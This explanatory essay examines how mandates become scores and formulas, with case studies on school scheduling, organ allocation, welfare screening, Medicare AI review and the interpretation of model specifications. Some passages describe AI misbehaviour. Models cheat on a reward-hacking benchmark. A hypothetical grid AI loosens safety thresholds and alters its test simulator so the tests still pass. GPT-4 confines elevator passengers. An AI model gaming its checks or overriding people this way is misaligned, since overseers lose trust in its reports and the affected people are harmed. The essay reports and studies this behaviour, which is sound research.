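In these experiments, somebody defined the right answer in advance as a large model's score or the result of a hidden test. The proofs likewise assume a true utility function that the designer has failed to write down. LaCroix treats the alignment of AI with human values as largely a problem of this kind, in which one party lacks information that another has. With complete information, the party giving the instructions could write a contract that controlled the other perfectly. The purpose here is hidden, as when a customer wants fresh groceries but can't watch the grocer choose them.

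People can disagree about a contested purpose even when they all have full information. Suppose three legislators wrote the benefits office's mandate. One counts speed and accuracy equally, as in the formula above. Another counts accuracy double, so that the gain is √*s* + 2√*a*, and the third counts speed double. Their ideal times on speed are five, two and eight hours, respectively. The slow office already had the ideal split for the legislator who counts accuracy double, so the target was wrong from the start. The legislator who counts speed double prefers even ten hours on speed to the original two, because the gain is 6.32 instead of 5.66. The three therefore disagree about when over-optimization begins, and even about whether the office ended up worse than it started.

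An office that spends ten hours on speed has still made an error, because all three legislators prefer eight hours to ten. The county could likewise reject clinic C, which scored worse than the others at every weight under discussion. Between two and eight hours, however, any change pleases one legislator and displeases another. Measuring the office cannot show that such a change was an error, because the legislators disagree about what to compare the measurement with.

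*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that even one person rarely has a coherent utility function. If so, the distance between a score and the "true" goal often has no definite size. Reward models can hide this problem. *The Specification Trap* notes that developers train them on judgements from people with incompatible values and combine those judgements by averaging or majority vote. The resulting score may predict the majority's choices well but still favour one side of a dispute.

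In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) makes the broader objection that values emerge from social practice and lose their meaning when designers extract them as quantities to optimize. Her example, taken from the political scientist James Scott, is German scientific forestry. Foresters planted timber trees in rows and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and the method became the world standard for a century. But the soil deteriorated and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease, until whole forests were dying. The example is stronger evidence for Goodhart's law than for her claim about values, because even people who cared only about timber had reason to regret the result.

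### Is caution enough?

One reply is that nobody has to optimize so hard. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits rather than maximizing one of them. A rough limit can work well. If the benefits office had to spend at least four hours on accuracy, it could spend no more than six on speed. The public's gain would then be 4.45, almost the maximum, and nobody would need to know the exact formula.

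Constraints help real systems too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to the test environment cut exploits by 87.7% without reducing success on the tasks. But some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones, so good behaviour on easy tasks may not carry over to difficult ones.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an AI system that maintains software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. A very capable system might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which would reduce the outage count, and then alter the simulator so that the tests still passed. Designers could forbid each trick they thought of, but there are too many to list. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, ruling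 out catastrophe would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. An incompetent system would be safe because it couldn't do enough to cause a catastrophe.

Their main proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. This is severe, since someone who knows that one blackout is bad can infer that the next one will be too. They also analyse a case in which similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the difficulty would remain. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a different model and reaches a mixed result. One theorem suggests that any significant error in describing human values leaves some catastrophic objectives possible, while another suggests that people can tolerate more error if many different outcomes would fully satisfy them.

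Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a little information about people's goals can produce a useful score if the system optimizes it only to a limited extent, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists, but not where it is. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, penalizing the language model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping early, and gave no better true score for a given amount of movement. The researchers could find where the true score peaked because they could measure it. To do the same, a benefits office would have to check a sample of its decisions for mistakes, which means spending time on the quality that its target doesn't measure.

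Caution works well against over-optimization and can keep the office away from outcomes that all three legislators reject, but it doesn't settle their dispute. The legislator who counts accuracy double would require at least eight hours on accuracy, while the one who counts speed double would accept two. If the target is speed, the office will spend only the minimum time on accuracy, so whoever sets that minimum decides how carefully the office treats claimants.

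## What was kept and what was lost when public bodies chose a formula?

The benefits office is invented, but real organizations have handed similar decisions to formulas. The five cases below concern when Boston's schools open, who receives a donated lung, which patients get extra nursing, which welfare applications Amsterdam investigates, and which treatments Medicare pays for. Each formula can be checked against the three tests of faithfulness: same verdicts, same reasons, and the same people entitled to settle and revise what the mandate means. Each should also be compared with what it replaced, which was sometimes a cruder formula or almost no check at all.

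### School start times in Boston

In December 2017 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously to change school start times for the first time in thirty years. It wanted more secondary students to start after 8 a.m. and more elementary students to finish before 4 p.m., and it wanted to put savings on buses back into schools. Research had linked high school starts before 8 a.m. to poorer learning (Route Fifty, *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*, 2019).

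The district had asked a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to find a schedule. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, explain why this is hard. Districts save money by spreading start times across the morning, so that one bus can serve several schools in turn. The cost of opening one school at 8:30 therefore depends on when the others open. In simplified form, the team looked for the schedule with the lowest total of

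bus costs + penalties for undesirable start and finish times

Nobody can work out full bus routes for every possible schedule, so the team approximated the bus costs. Its program then searched for better schedules by rescheduling a few schools at a time. Officials could alter the penalties and see what each change would cost.

The schedule did well on the committee's goals. The share of secondary students starting at 8:00 or later would have risen from about a quarter to more than nine in ten. But 85% of schools would have changed their hours. Because schools share buses, moving the high schools later would have pushed many elementary schools earlier, some to 7:15. Parents who had arranged jobs and childcare around the old hours protested, and The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) describes the resistance as fierce. The goals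 covered when each school would open and close, but not how far its hours would move. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan before the end of the month.

The MIT team found that most parents preferred a start soon after eight, and that under the old schedule the district distributed those times unequally. Withdrawing the plan left that inequality in place. Families with inconvenient hours had the most to gain from the change, but people who might gain usually protest less than people who are about to lose something.

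The district kept the same team's bus routes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that they had cut the fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017, removing about 50 buses and saving around $5 million. Hardly anyone in Boston wanted more buses for the same journeys, so the district could use a formula to reduce the number without taking sides. But setting start times required a choice between teenagers' sleep and younger children's afternoons, and families disagreed about it.

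### Who gets a donated lung?

US law requires the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the rules for sharing donated organs, to distribute them equitably. Under federal regulations, its policies should also seek the "best use of donated organs", avoid futile transplants and promote patients' access. For lung transplants, these aims conflict whenever the sickest patient isn't the one who would live longest with the donated lungs.

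The Network already used a formula for lungs, but only within fixed groups. The old system first sorted candidates into an ordered list of groups, such as people with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, and then ranked the members of each group by a Lung Allocation Score (OPTN, 2023). A patient 251 nautical miles away therefore came behind everyone in the nearer group, even if she was much sicker.

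On March 9, 2023 the Network dropped the groups and gave every candidate one composite score out of 100.

| Factor | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Blood type, height or immune sensitivity that makes a match harder to find | 15 |
| Having once donated an organ | 5 |
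| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 |

A child waiting for a lung automatically gets the 20 points. An adult can outrank that child only by scoring over 20 points more on the other factors, which is most of the scale for urgency. A table of draft weights in the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) already gave urgency and survival after transplant 25 points each, whereas the older score had given urgency twice the weight of survival.

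In 2020 the Network asked transplant professionals, patients and other members of the public to compare the factors two at a time, to help choose the weights. The method, called the analytic hierarchy process, turns such comparisons into percentages. If a respondent thinks urgency matters twice as much as age, and age three times as much as distance, the ratio is 6 : 3 : 1 and the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. The Network's lung committee considered the answers alongside computer simulations of who would live and die under different weights, and then made its own decision.

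The exercise had two weaknesses as a measure of what the public considers equitable. The participants were volunteers, who didn't necessarily represent the country, and they compared factors in the abstract. Someone who rates urgency and later survival as equally important has not said how many extra years of life for one patient would justify passing over another who may die this month. The committee still had to decide how many points each level of risk would earn. If most candidates had scored between 15 and 17 for expected survival, that factor would rarely have changed the order, even though it was worth up to 25 points.

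The early results were good. HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*, from the federal agency that oversees the Network, compares the year after the change with the period before it. Transplants rose from 281 to 327 for every 100 years patients spent waiting. Deaths and removals from the list because patients were too sick fell from 24 to 17 (29%). But there was no comparison group, and surgeons' habits also change over time. OPTN (2024) warned that it was still early and that changes in clinical practice might affect the system. It also found that patients who needed a heart as well as lungs were waiting longer.

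People with blood type O, who can accept lungs only from type O donors, did worse than the committee had intended, so it gave them more points on September 27, 2023, less than seven months after the launch. HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* notes the change. A later review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, finds that access improved for women, short candidates and some patients whose immune systems reject many donors. It also finds that type O patients are still at a disadvantage, as are patients at hospitals that turn down more of the lungs they are offered. Lungs now travel further, and organizations more often skip down the ranked list to place them. No choice of weights can prevent this skipping, because it happens after the computer has produced the list.

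The Network still reviews the results, and its lung committee met in May 2025 to discuss a two-year monitoring report (OPTN, 2025). The Network has adopted the same framework for all solid organs, according to a talk the committee's vice-chair gave for the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2024), but in 2024 it still allocated only lungs this way.

### A health score that predicted cost

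Many American hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complex needs extra nurses, appointments and help with medicines. The organizations, not a legislature, set the programs' mandate, which amounted to helping the people who would benefit most. To find those people, many bought software that scored patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The industry applied such scores to roughly 200 million people a year, and some users were government agencies.

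The product used a patient's insurance records, leaving out race, to predict how much the patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored in the top 3%. For patients above the 55th percentile, it showed doctors the scores and asked them to consider a referral.

Among patients whose scores were at the threshold for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But the hospital and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Sick people who couldn't get to a doctor cost less, so the score ranked them as healthy.

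A test of whether the predictions matched the bills would have found no bias. The bias came from the target, the quantity the designers had chosen to predict. The researchers trained new models on the same records with three different targets and looked at who ended up in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Black patients' share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
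| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and this version reduced that gap by 84%. This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the gap, because the patients and records stayed the same. Chronic conditions may still be the wrong target. A condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are. The sickest patients also aren't always the ones an extra nurse can help most.

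Doctors in the program could overrule the score, but they corrected only a small part of the gap. It is therefore not clear that returning the whole decision to them would have been fairer than changing the target.

Soon after the study appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators asked UnitedHealth, the manufacturer's parent company, to show that the product was not discriminatory. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. Neither step shows how many hospitals changed their target.

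Public agencies make the same substitution. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, describe a tool in Santa Clara County, California, that predicts which homeless people will cost public services the most, so that the county can house them first. They call choosing what to predict an ethical decision. Targeting cost may be justifiable, since the people who cost the most are often in great need and the savings could help others. But the tool could pass over young people who cost little now and will suffer for longer. Its creators called it "a fair, objective tool for triage", and Levy and colleagues reply that this can be true only after somebody has decided which outcome to predict.

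### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Dutch cities must pay social assistance to residents who can't support themselves, and must check that applicants are entitled to it. Earlier Dutch systems for detecting benefit fraud had harmed innocent people. Amsterdam set out to do better, and according to an account published by the Pulitzer Center, the city aimed to protect vulnerable residents rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible.

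According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about an application to label it as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label. The city trained the program on records of past applications, so it learned which applications resembled those that investigators had found problems with. That isn't quite the same as learning which applications contained errors. If investigators had looked harder at one group, they would have found more mistakes there, and the program would have learned to label more of that group's applications as worth investigating.

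To guard against this risk, Amsterdam tested for bias, consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, and published documents about the system. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). The first version of Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers changed how much each past case counted in training, and the gap shrank in tests.

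The city also had to choose what equal treatment meant. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 200 from the first group and 100 from the second contain errors. In each group, a program flags half of the applications with errors and a tenth of the sound ones.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors, flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Sound applications, flagged | 80 | 90 |
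| Chance that a sound application gets flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 44% | 64% |

An honest applicant is equally likely to be flagged in either group, but a flag is much less reliable in the second. As long as the groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, a program that makes mistakes can't in general equalize both measures. Better engineering can reduce the program's mistakes, but the city still has to decide which kind of equality it owes its residents.

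The city ran a pilot on real applications from April to July 2023. The Pulitzer Center reports that some bias remained, including against women, and that the program now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. The correction that had worked on old records did not work on new ones. The pilot also did not show that the program was better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed attention.

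Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, was among the critics who had objected to the whole idea. He was astonished to hear that the city planned to assess every welfare application with an algorithm (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025, *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*). Even a perfectly balanced error rate would not have resolved his objection. According to the Pulitzer Center, Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, had hoped to remove bias from the existing process and thought the promising early results had vindicated the team's approach.

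The city stopped the project later in 2023 and left the screening to its caseworkers. They may well be biased too, but no one can rerun their decisions on last year's applications with one fact changed, so the city knows less about their mistakes than about the program's.

### Medicare's test of AI review

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled Americans, covers only care that is "reasonable and necessary" to diagnose or treat a patient. Officials have struggled to define this phrase. In January 2021 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the program, issued a rule that would have defined the phrase and automatically covered certain new medical devices for four years. A device would have qualified if the Food and Drug Administration had designated it a breakthrough and approved it for sale.

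CMS repealed the rule before it took effect and went back to the vague phrase. *Medicare Coverage of Innovative Technology (MCIT) and Definition of “Reasonable and Necessary”* (CMS, 2021) explains that the other agency's standard was an inaccurate proxy, because a device that is safe and effective for younger, healthier trial volunteers may not be for Medicare's patients. The rule would also have made it hard for CMS to stop paying for a device that turned out to hurt people.

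In January 2026 CMS kept the phrase but changed who applies it. Under its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, technology companies in six states use AI to help review a list of treatments that includes steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. A doctor can ask for approval beforehand, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

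CMS pays each company a share of what Medicare saves. As it set out in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (CMS, 2025), the payment for refusing a request is roughly

average past claim × (1 − past denial rate) × company's share × quality adjustment

The second term removes refusals that Medicare's existing contractors would have made anyway. Suppose a treatment usually costs Medicare $5,000, contractors used to deny 3% of claims for it, and the company's share is 20%. The company earns $5,000 × 0.97 × 0.20 = $970 for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval.

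The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* (CMS) lists the safeguards. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of reviewing it again. CMS audits decisions, pays the company only once per patient for a given treatment, and takes the money back if an appeal succeeds.

The last safeguard works only if somebody appeals. Representative DelBene's office (2026) cites a federal inspector's finding that appeals overturned 75% of refusals in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. That figure covers only refusals that patients or doctors appealed, about 1% of the total in the inspector's 2018 report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%, based on records it obtained by suing CMS. In the example,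 a company with the worst score would still earn at least $873 for a refusal that nobody contested.

The old arrangement had the opposite bias, because doctors in traditional Medicare earn more by providing more care and contractors manually reviewed fewer than 1% of claims. CMS cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on care of little value. It also has evidence that requiring prior approval can work. After it did so for a group of outpatient procedures such as eyelid surgery, spending on them between July and December fell from $51 million in 2019 to $35 million in 2023. An evaluation of prior approval for routine ambulance trips found no harm to patients' health or access to care. In those programs, however, CMS did not pay the reviewers out of the savings.

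The first months of WISeR went badly. Companies were supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports that CMS told the New Jersey contractor in February that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and told the Arizona contractor that it had sent no letters. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. Figures from Senator Cantwell's office show that approval of urgent requests at the University of Washington's hospitals went from one day to between 15 and 20 days. Doctors called the trial "horrendous" in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

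Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Private insurers in three other markets refused at least one in eight standard requests in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The comparison is suggestive but can't show that Virtix was wrong, because CMS chose treatments it already suspected were wasteful. Before the launch, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. For a while, then, whether a company approved an injection could depend on which state the patient lived in and whether the software there was ready.

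CMS maintains that it has not changed what Medicare covers. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (GAO, 2026) that CMS had effectively transferred authority to decide these claims to the companies, because the existing contractors must follow the companies' decisions. It added that the companies' technology and pay could affect the results, and that CMS should have submitted the program to Congress before starting it.

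According to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, CMS postponed the requirement for two of the treatments in April. A House committee voted in June to cut off the program's money, but its bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the program running expires on December 11. CMS may expand the program. It chose the first treatments partly because patients could safely wait for them, but a planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment and air ambulances among possible additions.

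### The cases against the three tests

| Case | Same verdicts? | Same reasons? | Same people in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston start times | Met the committee's goals, but parents rejected the schedule | Left out disruption to families | Yes, and the district withdrew the plan |
| Lungs | Apparently closer to the mandate than before, with a gap for blood type O | Mostly, since each factor reflects an aim in the regulations | Yes, and the committee changed the points |
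| Health-risk score | No, it passed over sicker Black patients | No, cost replaced need | Only partly, since the manufacturer chose the target |
| Smart Check | Bias remained, with no proven gain over caseworkers | Partly, since it learned from past investigations | Yes, and the city stopped the project |
| WISeR | Unknown | Same criteria on paper, but refusals earn money | Largely not, though patients can appeal |

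The lung score did best, and it had advantages the others lacked. The Network was replacing one formula with another, so it already had years of data on who died waiting. The regulations named several of the aims to balance. Deaths on the waiting list are also a much closer measure of the mandate's aims than medical bills are of need.

All five formulas made somebody's priorities easier to examine. Two lung patients with the same medical facts now get the same points for those facts in every state. Obermeyer and colleagues could change the target and count who gained, and Boston's officials could see what younger children would lose if teenagers started school later. Levy and colleagues argue that formalizing a vague policy can, at its best, give people something specific to contest. But people can contest a formula only if they can see it. The lung committee publishes its weights, whereas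 EFF had to go to court for WISeR's records.

A formula can also give officials something to blame. When Stanford's medical center put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers for Covid vaccines, its staff blamed a "very complex algorithm". Levy and colleagues point out that the algorithm had followed the rules that people at the hospital gave it.

These five cases can't show how often formulas succeed. Researchers and reporters chose most of them because something had gone wrong or the stakes were high, and a formula that schedules rubbish trucks well is unlikely to be investigated. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. WISeR combined new software, new companies, a new way of paying them and a hurried launch, so its delays are weak evidence about AI review in general. Even good measurements of a formula's results can't establish that being under 18 should earn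 20 points rather than 15.

WISeR could eventually supply better evidence than the other four, because it covers only six states, which CMS can compare with the rest. In a fair test, independent doctors would review a random sample of approvals and refusals without knowing which were which, and do the same for claims in states outside the program. That would measure how much wasteful care was approved and how much necessary care was refused. By June 2026 CMS had released no comprehensive data.

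## Do programmers and language models read the same mandate alike?

The companies in Medicare's trial all apply the phrase "reasonable and necessary", but each uses its own software. This matters because experiments show that programmers have to decide a great deal when they turn a law into code, even if the law only sets a number.

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues described an experiment in which 52 programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit. The programmers were computer science students at the US Military Academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Each had two weeks to write a program that found violations and issued mock tickets, using the speeds that a commuter's Toyota Prius had recorded and the limits along its route. One group had to follow the letter of the law and another its intent.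 A third received a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

The drive lasted 66 minutes. The driver rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than 10 miles an hour. According to Beyer's *Can We Harness AI?* (2023), the group following the letter of the law still issued 498 tickets, while the group following its intent issued one. Each figure presumably summarizes a group of programs, because *Strict-ish liability?* (Practical Ethics) reports individual results ranging from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

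The same facts can produce very different totals. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second, and a driver spends four minutes at 57 miles an hour where the limit is 55. A program that counts each reading as an offence issues 240 tickets. A program that counts the whole stretch as one offence issues a single ticket, and a program that allows a margin of five miles an hour issues none. The speed limit doesn't settle which is right, because the people who wrote it expected a police officer to catch a driver once, not a machine to watch the whole journey. Hills added another problem, since the Prius sometimes went over the limit even with its cruise control set to exactly that speed.

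The programs that followed the letter of the law were not necessarily the most faithful to its intent. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that lawmakers write such laws expecting officials to be lenient, so perfect enforcement makes the laws harsher than anyone intended. The students seemed to agree: all but one said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, and the other would accept it if she could write in a secret exemption for herself (Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013)). But an officer's leniency may depend on who is driving, while a margin of five miles an hour is the same for everyone. The students chose that margin in the experiment, though the legislature could vote for one openly.

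### When people code a statute

Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) write in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that people used to see coding a law as largely literal translation, a view that recent researchers question. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tested how closely three legally trained research assistants would agree when they coded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week, the assistants worked separately on the sections that allow "fair dealing" with other people's work for purposes such as study, criticism and parody. In the second week, they coded different sections after a two-hour meeting to agree on the basic terms.

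The researchers then counted how many terms and rules each pair of coders shared. They counted again after tidying the code, for example by removing words like "the" and putting verbs in the same tense.

| | Terms in common | Rules in common |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 4.27% | 0% |
| Week 1, after tidying | 39.62% | 16.85% |
| Week 2, with agreed terms | 57.64% | 1.01% |
| Week 2, after tidying | 84.86% | 38.72% |

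These figures exaggerate the disagreement about what the law means, because the count compares the text of the code rather than its results. One coder used a single term for "research or study" where another used eight. A coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or two, and the program will behave the same way. A better test would have run all three programs on the same disputes and compared the verdicts. With only three coders, and different sections each week, the study is weak evidence for how much the meeting helped. It does suggest that agreeing on vocabulary doesn't bring agreement on rules, since even in the second week, after tidying, the coders shared fewer than two rules in five.

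The coders could mark terms that needed human interpretation with an asterisk. A program can then handle the structure of a law and leave a word like "fair" for a person to judge, which preserves more of the mandate than inventing a definition would.

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a program that would tell people which debts bankruptcy could cancel, then checked the results. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. That part of the Code covers debts from fraud, child support or alimony, and student loans. Courts agree that each debt must be assessed separately, so a person who owes both child support and a student loan needs an answer about each.

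Only two of the 15 programs gave correct and complete advice about all three. One came from a team with a law student and one from a team without. Several teams believed that people who had committed fraud could escape their debts by taking out a student loan. One programmer remarked that this "doesn't seem right" but thought it was what the text said. In the mixed teams, the law students usually understood the statute but wrote vague instructions and left the testing to their partners.

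The statute also lets people cancel student loans if repaying them would impose "undue hardship", but the courts themselves disagree about what that means. Most federal appeals courts require debtors to prove that they can't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this will probably continue, and that they have tried in good faith to pay. Others use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances.

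None of the nine teams without a law student recognized "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out, so its program never allowed a student loan to be cancelled. All six teams with a law student saw the ambiguity. One sent users to a lawyer. The other five tried to define the phrase in terms a computer could check, but their definitions were stricter than the courts'. Many replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although judges have cancelled the loans of people above it. One program asked whether users would be unable to afford food, water or other basic necessities, while courts have also allowed debtors a small amount of recreation, such as a television or a pet.

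The law students wanted a clear boundary, and the clear boundaries available were harsh. They showed no sign of wanting to be hard on debtors. The participants were students with at most five hours for the task, so a well-funded company might do better. Still, 15 of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their programs to decide cases, while none of the law students were.

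### From a written principle to a reward

A language model seems to avoid these problems, because an official can give it the mandate in words and ask it to apply them to each case. According to *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), some advocates think models are already "good enough" for judges to consider using them to help interpret legal texts.

The model still has to choose an interpretation. Told to enforce a speed limit, it has to decide whether 240 readings are 240 offences. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A couple asked to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and GPT-4 locked them in the elevator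 for their own safety. When told that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might now do more harm than good. The laws hadn't changed, and they don't specify how to weigh confinement against infection.

Developers also use written principles to train models. A model specification, sometimes called a constitution, is a document that states how a language model should behave. He and colleagues describe how the AI company Anthropic used one in a method called Constitutional AI:

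1. A model answers a large number of requests, many of them potentially harmful.
2. A copy of the model criticizes each answer in light of a principle drawn at random from the document, and the original model revises the answer.
3. Developers train a new model on the revised answers.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a model acting as judge picks the one that better follows a principle, again drawn at random.
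5. Developers use these choices to train the model further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it so that it earns a higher reward.

The reward in the last step has to be a number, because the training program needs to know how far to adjust the model and in which direction. Developers usually get this number from a reward model, which they fit so that

chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

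If judges prefer A four times out of five, the two scores differ by about 1.39, and if they prefer it three times out of five, by about 0.41. The smaller difference doesn't show whether the dissenting judges misread the principle, read it in a different but reasonable way, or found the answers so similar that they picked almost at random.

Some developers use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Suppose a benefits office trains a model to write decision letters, and a judge awards three points for citing the right rule, two for explaining how to appeal and one for plain language. The criteria are written in words, but the reward is the total number of points. A letter that only cites the right rule scores the same as a clear letter that explains how to appeal but cites the wrong rule. Whoever set the points may not have noticed that they were treating these two letters as equally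 good.

A written specification therefore adds a step before the objective function rather than replacing it. This helps because people can read and debate written principles far more easily than they can examine a reward model. But the model learns from the judge's interpretation of those principles. If the judge interprets "minimize harm" as covering only physical injury, the reward won't penalize a cruel remark, regardless of what the authors intended.

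### How often models disagree

He and colleagues measured how often language models disagree about whether an answer follows a rule. They rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution as plain rules and gave them to five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model judged whether the chatbot's answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The share was more than 85% for two of those rules, one about equality and fair treatment and one saying that answers should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

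Unanimity among five judges is a demanding test. If each judge independently departed from the usual answer just 13% of the time, the panel would fail to agree in about half of cases. The 85% figure is harder to dismiss, because it is close to the 94% that five judges would produce by tossing coins. Part of the trouble may be that the researchers applied every rule to every conversation, and it is hard to tell whether a soup recipe, for example, indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

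The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the judges agree and highest when they divide evenly. On a yes-or-no question, a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 bits and a three-to-two split has 0.97. For the five rules that caused the most disagreement, they then told all the models to use the same method of reading. The 12 methods came from legal practice and included reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. Without instructions, disagreement was at or near its highest for all five rules, so the instructions generally reduced it, though some did so much more than others. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average when given no instructions.

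Allowing fewer methods of reading can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues write that it can't. If nine methods lead to "yes" and one to "no", the judges mostly agree, but if only one of each kind remains, they split evenly. Allowing only a single method removes this source of disagreement, provided the models apply it correctly. But somebody has to choose that method, and judges and law professors have disagreed for generations about which one to use.

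They also propose rewriting the rules themselves. Their program looks for the wording with the lowest total of

worst disagreement in any test case + penalty for undesirable wording

The penalty can discourage long rules or large departures from the original. Without it, the program could score very well by replacing a rule about fairness with "answer in English", which produces almost no disagreement. Even with the penalty, the program rewards agreement, not accuracy. Suppose five models read "fair and adequate access" and split three to two between the county's clinics A and B. Adding "count each person without a car three times" would make them unanimous for B, but it would also settle the county's dispute in favor of one side.

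Developers' own specifications contain similar gaps. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request, and another model scored every answer from zero to six for how strongly it favoured each value. On more than 70,000 requests, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models.

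Models from different companies follow different documents, so their disagreements don't show that any one document is unclear. The better evidence comes from five OpenAI models that share a published specification. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether the answers complied with it. All five OpenAI models failed together on 1.1% of a random sample of requests. That rate was 9.7% on the requests where the five had disagreed most with each other, and 0.7% where they had disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues reason that if very different answers all break the rules, the rules probably conflict. That is plausible, and they found direct contradictions when they read such cases. But one company trained all five models, so they could also share a fault.

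The judges caused as much difficulty as the models they were judging. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Some of that would happen by luck, which a statistic called kappa removes:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

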